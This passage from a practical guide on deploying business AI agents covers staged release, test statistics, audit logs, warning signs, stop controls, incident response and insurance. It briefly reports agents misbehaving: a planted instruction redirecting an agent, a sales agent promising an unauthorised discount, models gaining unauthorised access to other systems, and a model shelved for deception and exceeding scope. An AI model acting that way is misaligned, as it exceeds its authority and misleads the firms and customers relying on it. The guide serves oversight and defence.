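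A proof guarantees only what the specification states, so a program proved never to crash can still add tax twice. A specification can also be too weak. If it requires only that a list of invoices come out in date order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. A person therefore has to read the specification and the proof's assumptions. The agent must not be able to change the checker, or to change the specification or assumptions after the person has read them.

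Proofs work best where the right answer is easy to state but hard to test fully, such as in a tax calculation, a check on who may open a file, or code that reads files from strangers. They can't show whether customers will find an invoice page clear.

### What a coding agent may say in public

Coding agents also deal with outsiders, mostly other programmers. Some users of Anthropic's automated reviewer keep a person involved in these exchanges. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineering manager at Garner Health who has set the reviewer never to approve messages to other people, and an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who checks each code review before the agent posts it on his behalf. The reviewer also checks whether code is about to be uploaded somewhere public, since an upload that is routine in a private project can be a leak in a public one.

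An agent that pastes an error log into a public bug report may publish customers' names, and one that describes an unfixed security flaw there tells attackers about it before the project's maintainers can act. The agent should draft the report and let a person submit it, through the project's private channel if it describes a security flaw.

Many projects require people who contribute code to make a legal statement that they have the right to submit it, and some have them sign an agreement about its future use. An agent shouldn't make the statement or sign the agreement. Some projects also refuse AI-written contributions, so a person should check the project's rules before the agent starts work.

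Releasing a package, a bundle of code that other developers install by name, should also need a person's approval. Other firms' systems may install the new version automatically within minutes, and withdrawing it won't remove those copies. The agent can prepare the package and write the release notes. The person who publishes it should check the list of files for anything internal and check the notes for promises, such as a claim that the new version works with all existing code.

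An agent can also accept licence terms without anyone noticing. Some installers have an option that accepts the licence automatically, and an agent trying to finish a task may well use it. Some open-source licences require a firm that distributes software containing the licensed code to release its own source code too. By default, Anthropic's reviewer lets agents install packages that the project already lists, which is a sensible limit. For a new package, software can check the licence against a list approved by the legal team and send anything else to a person. If an installer requires acceptance of terms, the installation should fail in the agent's environment until an authorised person has read and accepted them.

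## Testing, monitoring and stopping agents

A firm sets an agent's limits by predicting how the agent will behave, and some of those predictions will be wrong. The firm can find many of these mistakes cheaply by testing the agent before it contacts anyone. After that, the firm needs to notice problems early and be able to stop the agent.

### Releasing an agent in stages

Suppose Halden Sensors wants its sales agent to answer enquiries and issue quotes. It could release the agent in four stages. A serious error here is an unauthorised promise, a false statement about a product or delivery, or a leak of another customer's data.

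| Stage | What the agent does | Result that allows the next stage | Result that reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Answers 300 past enquiries, using copies of the real systems | No serious errors, and at least 285 fully correct answers | Any serious error: fix the agent and test it on new cases |
| Draft only | Drafts replies to live enquiries for a salesperson to check and send | No serious errors in 300 drafts | Any serious error: back to replay |
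| Small limits | Replies alone to 20 existing customers a day, with quotes up to $2,000 | No serious errors in 1,000 messages, all read by a person the same day | Any serious error: back to draft only |
| Wider limits | Takes on new customers or larger quotes, one change at a time | A month without a warning sign | A warning sign: back to the previous limits. A serious error: back to draft only |

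Replaying recorded conversations can't hurt anyone, but a replay stops being realistic once the agent says something the salesperson didn't, because the customer's next message still answers the salesperson. Live drafts fill part of that gap if the salesperson actually reads them. Halden can check this by planting faults in some drafts. AI developers use a method similar to replay. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulated deployment with the company's own coding traffic.

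Halden should set the pass marks before it sees any results, because a team that wants to launch can find a reason to excuse a bad answer. Repeating a test until the agent passes is also misleading. An agent with a 1% error rate has only a 5% chance of completing 300 cases without an error, but about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts.

Strict pass marks can also fail an agent whose error rate is acceptable. An agent that makes one serious error per 1,000 messages on average would pass the third stage only 37% of the time. If Halden can accept that error rate, it should allow one error in the third stage and write that down beforehand.

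Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, released coding agents in a similar order, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. From October 2025 it gave two agents to its own staff only, for use on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile it built central logging and ran test attacks on its new controls. In this first phase, GovTech found faulty network settings and learned that developers were getting too many approval requests. It is now extending access to developers in other agencies, then to contractors. The case study gives no numerical test for moving from one phase to the next.

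The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent, so the firm can return to one whose behaviour it knows.

### How much a clean test proves

As with the buyer's 300 clean requests for quotes, *n* independent cases without a failure make a failure rate above about 3/*n* unlikely. The figure comes from setting the chance of a clean test, which is (1 − *p*)^*n* at a failure rate of *p*, to 5%:

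*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

If Halden sends 10,000 messages after 300 test cases with no failures, the test hasn't ruled out 100 bad messages. Reducing that number to ten takes 3,000 test cases with no failures. If one of the 300 cases fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

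The rule assumes that the test cases resemble the agent's future work and that whoever marks them catches every failure. If the marker misses half the serious errors, 300 clean results are consistent with a true rate as high as 2%. IMDA recommends running each test several times, which reveals unstable behaviour. But 30 enquiries run ten times each are much weaker evidence than 300 different enquiries.

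### Rare losses and deliberate attacks

If one purchase order in 5,000 goes wrong and costs the firm $200,000, the average loss is $40 per order, yet a test of 300 orders has a 94% chance of missing the problem. Running 15,000 tests would probably reveal it, but it's usually easier to cause the failure deliberately in a copy of the system and check whether the agent's limits hold.

A firm can test limits that software enforces without running the agent. A tester can send the purchasing system an order for $50,000 from the agent's account and confirm that the system rejects it. The result doesn't depend on how often a model would attempt such an order. The tester should also try several smaller orders, an order in another currency and two orders at the same moment.

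Attacks need separate tests because an attacker can repeat whatever works. Even if a planted sentence works on only one quote in a thousand, a supplier who finds that sentence can send it every time. Testers therefore need to adjust their attacks based on the agent's responses, as a dishonest supplier would. They should also design attacks around the agent's job. When Google and Singapore government agencies tested agents that examined other companies' chatbots, they considered what a malicious chatbot might say. IMDA reported that in some runs, an instruction in a chatbot's reply sent the agent to an arbitrary web address.

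Halden should treat one successful attack as a failed test, then fix the weakness and invite the testers to get around the fix.

### What the log must hold

If a customer disputes a quote six months later, Halden has to reconstruct how the agent came to send it. It can't just run the agent again, because the Five Eyes agencies warn that identical prompts can lead to different actions. The log needs at least these records:

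| Record | What to keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The task, who gave it, and the standing instructions at the time | Shows what the firm asked for |
| What the agent read | The emails, files and database entries as they stood then | A price may have changed since, or a file may contain planted text |
| Rule applied | Each check, its version and its result | Shows whether a control failed or never ran |
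| Approver | The person's name, what they saw, and when they opened and answered the request | Separates a bad decision from a misleading request |
| Exact message or order | The final text, attachments and recipients | The draft may differ from what the firm sent |
| Model version | The precise version, with the versions of its tools | The vendor may have changed the model since |

Any reasoning the model wrote is also worth keeping because it can give investigators a lead, though IMDA warns that it may not faithfully explain the action. In one of the Singapore tests, an agent filling in applications for social assistance often included personal details that the form didn't need. Its written reasoning suggested that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes acted as if it had to pass on everything it had received.

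The firm should deny the agent any rights over the log. It should also have a person review every request to delete records, as the Five Eyes agencies advise. Since the log will hold customers' data, the firm needs to restrict who can read it and decide how long to keep it.

### Chains of agents

Even a complete log for each agent may not show who made a decision. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of several agents that together approve a payment or update a record, with one planning, one retrieving information and one acting. When the result is wrong, investigators can't easily tell which part of the work caused the error or who should answer for it, because each agent did only a small part.

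Suppose the furniture maker uses three agents to buy cartons. The first summarises the quotes but leaves out the wall thickness. The second picks the cheapest supplier, whose cartons are single-walled, and the third places the order. The third agent's log records an instruction from the second, and the second's log records a choice based on the first agent's summary. Every entry is accurate, but no person or agent decided to buy single-walled cartons.

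The agencies recommend a unified log of everything that agents send one another. For the furniture maker, one task number could follow the purchase through all three agents. At each handover, the log would record who asked for the work, which restrictions applied and what the next agent received. Investigators could then see that the words "last year's specification" disappeared at the first handover. The whole chain also needs a named owner, because the owners of the three agents could each show that their own agent did its job.

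### Warning signs

Halden might begin with the thresholds below and adjust them after a month of normal use.

| Sign | Threshold | Possible cause | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated blocked actions | Three in one task | An overeager agent, a planted instruction or a badly written rule | Software pauses the task |
| Orders just under a limit | More than a quarter of a week's orders within 10% of the limit | Split orders, or a supplier who has learned the limit | A buyer reads those orders the same day |
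| Rising discounts | A weekly average one percentage point above the previous eight weeks | Customers have learned what to say to the agent | The limit drops to its earlier level during a review |
| Complaints | Two about the same statement, or one about an unauthorised promise | A wrong record or an invented claim | The agent returns to draft-only mode |
| Approvals within seconds | More than a tenth in under ten seconds | Approval fatigue, or requests too trivial to need approval | The approver gets fewer requests and a planted test |

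The last threshold depends on how long a request takes to read. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took a median of 33 seconds with the best design. That means few people could judge a similar request in ten seconds.

A warning sign needs investigation, but it often has an innocent explanation. If a standard pallet costs slightly less than the $500 limit, for example, many orders will fall just below it. IMDA suggests matching the response to the risk, so that minor alerts wait for a scheduled review and serious ones stop the agent until a person has reviewed them.

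A lack of alarms is weak evidence that an agent is behaving properly. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, and that one had gone undetected for months. Halden should compare the agent's log with records the agent doesn't produce, such as the mail server's list of sent messages and the bank statement. It should also trigger each alarm from time to time to check that somebody responds.

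### Who can stop the agent

Anyone who works with the agent, including a junior salesperson who sees a strange email, should be able to pause it without asking permission. An unnecessary pause slows Halden's replies for a few hours, but waiting for the head of sales to come out of a meeting could do much more harm. Only the agent's owner should be able to restart it, and only after a second person has agreed that the cause is clear. If the agent works at night, someone with the power to stop it has to be on call.

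Automatic monitors may also pause the agent, but they shouldn't restart it.

The stop control has to work outside the model. Disabling the agent's account prevents further actions, whereas typing "stop" into a chat only adds text that the model may misread. The control should also hold queued messages and list unfinished tasks, since an agent may have ordered goods without yet booking their delivery. Staff then need to be able to finish these tasks by hand. IMDA warns that people can lose this skill once agents take over routine work.

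### The first day after a wrong promise

A distributor thanks Halden for "20% off everything until June". Halden's AI agent, which is limited to 5% discounts, made the offer in the body of an email, where the quote tool couldn't check it.

- **9:00 to 9:15, stop the agent.** The salesperson who reads the message pauses the agent and calls its owner. Nobody asks the agent to repair the damage. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted by TechTarget, warns that an agent can make a wrong decision worse by acting further on it.
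- **9:15 to 10:00, revoke its credentials and preserve the log.** The security team cancels the agent's access tokens and logins, along with those of any agents it started. It copies the log, the agent's memory and its instructions to a place that nobody can edit, before anyone changes a setting.
- **10:00 to 11:00, find every affected counterparty.** Staff search the mail server for the offer and for other wordings of it, instead of relying on the agent's own account. They find 40 recipients. Six have placed orders worth $10,000 each at list price.
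- **11:00 to noon, correct the promise.** A named manager withdraws the offer from the 34 distributors that haven't accepted it and asks whether any have already relied on it. This can't wait for the full investigation, because each of them could still accept.
- **Noon to 3:00, decide whether to honour it.** The six that ordered probably have contracts. The extra 15% would cost Halden $9,000 in all, less than a dispute with six customers, so it honours the orders and states in writing that the discount was an exception.
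- **By 5:00, notify.** The owner informs senior management, the agent's vendor and the insurer, since late notice can endanger a claim.

If the agent had also leaked personal data covered by GDPR, Halden would generally have to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

The next day, the team looks for the cause and adds the case to the replay set. The agent restarts in draft-only mode. The Five Eyes agencies advise firms to test their response plans. A drill with an invented promise would show, for example, whether anyone knows how to search all sent mail in under an hour.

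### Retesting when the model changes

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the model was meant for ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding product. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported what it had done. According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the request without checking back.

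A firm that switches to a newer model therefore can't assume it will keep to its limits at least as well as the old one. A purchasing or sales agent depends most on staying within scope and reporting honestly. OpenAI caught the problem in this case, but it doesn't test whether a model follows Halden's rules on delivery dates, so a model can pass OpenAI's tests and still fail Halden's.

OpenAI applies a similar check to its own staff's use of its models. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, it added an alignment evaluation that could block such use.

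OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the later steps, which are close monitoring inside the company and then safeguards for outside customers.

A safer model can also disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards might mistake such work for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If this happens when a firm's own software calls the model directly, the task stops. A purchasing agent could halt after accepting a quote but before sending the order, so the retest should include interrupted tasks.

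Halden can run the old and new models on the same 300 cases and look only at the cases where their results differ. Suppose the new model fails eight cases that the old one passed, and passes one that the old one failed. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so Halden should keep the old model while it investigates. If the new model passes this comparison, it still needs the attack tests and a period in draft-only mode.

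IMDA lists other changes that should trigger a review, including new tools and a new business setting. It accepts a lighter review for small changes to the instructions. Rerunning the replay cases takes little enough effort to do even after these small changes.

### Terms to seek from the vendor

Halden can retest after a model change only if it knows about the change. Its contract should fix the model version and require the vendor to give perhaps 60 days' notice of a change and keep the old version available during that time. An urgent security fix may need shorter notice.

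Halden also needs:

- its own control for stopping the agent, which works when the vendor's support desk is closed;
- full logs in a form it can export, including after the contract ends;
- notice within 24 hours of any incident that could affect its agent or data;
- permission to stage attacks on the agent;
- limits on how the vendor may use its data;
- a promise to pay for losses that the vendor's own faults cause.

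IMDA also advises asking the vendor for narrowly scoped access keys and a separate identity for each agent. If the vendor can't supply such controls, IMDA suggests considering another product or giving the agent a narrower task.

A small customer may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. The stop control and the logs then matter more than the promise to pay, which often has a low cap. If Halden pays $500 a month and the vendor limits its liability to a year's fees, the most Halden could recover is $6,000, which is less than the $9,000 that the discount email alone cost.

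### Insurance for agent errors

Insurance may not cover the rest. In August 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover mistakes in professional work, and most policyholders hadn't checked theirs.

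In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says in an interview that insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it. Her company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so she has a commercial interest in this gap. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, wants narrower wording and warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

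Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new insurance exclusions, and much will depend on their exact wording. Suppose Halden's agent recommends a freezer sensor, the sensor fails because of a manufacturing fault, and a distributor's food spoils. If the policy excludes any loss "arising out of" AI, the insurer might cite the recommendation to deny the claim, and Halden would reply that the fault had nothing to do with AI.

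Cyber insurance has a different gap, because a policy that pays only for unauthorised access might not cover a loss caused by an agent with valid credentials. Insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack, and agents now raise new questions about that definition, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Salangsang's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) opens with the deletion at PocketOS, which is a hard case because the agent used a valid token and no outsider broke in.

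Some new companies offer cover designed for agents. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that one of them, Harbor, has raised $10 million. Harbor plans to monitor a customer's agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. A buyer should ask how large a loss Harbor could pay for.

Halden should ask its insurer, in writing, whether its policies cover a false statement by an agent, a deletion made with valid credentials and a payment triggered by planted text. It should also tell the insurer when the agent moves beyond draft-only mode. If Halden's insurance application said that a person approves every quote and this is no longer true, the insurer may have grounds to refuse a claim. Even a generous policy is unlikely to cover a discount that Halden chose to honour, so Halden should set the agent's limits as if it will bear that loss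 itself.
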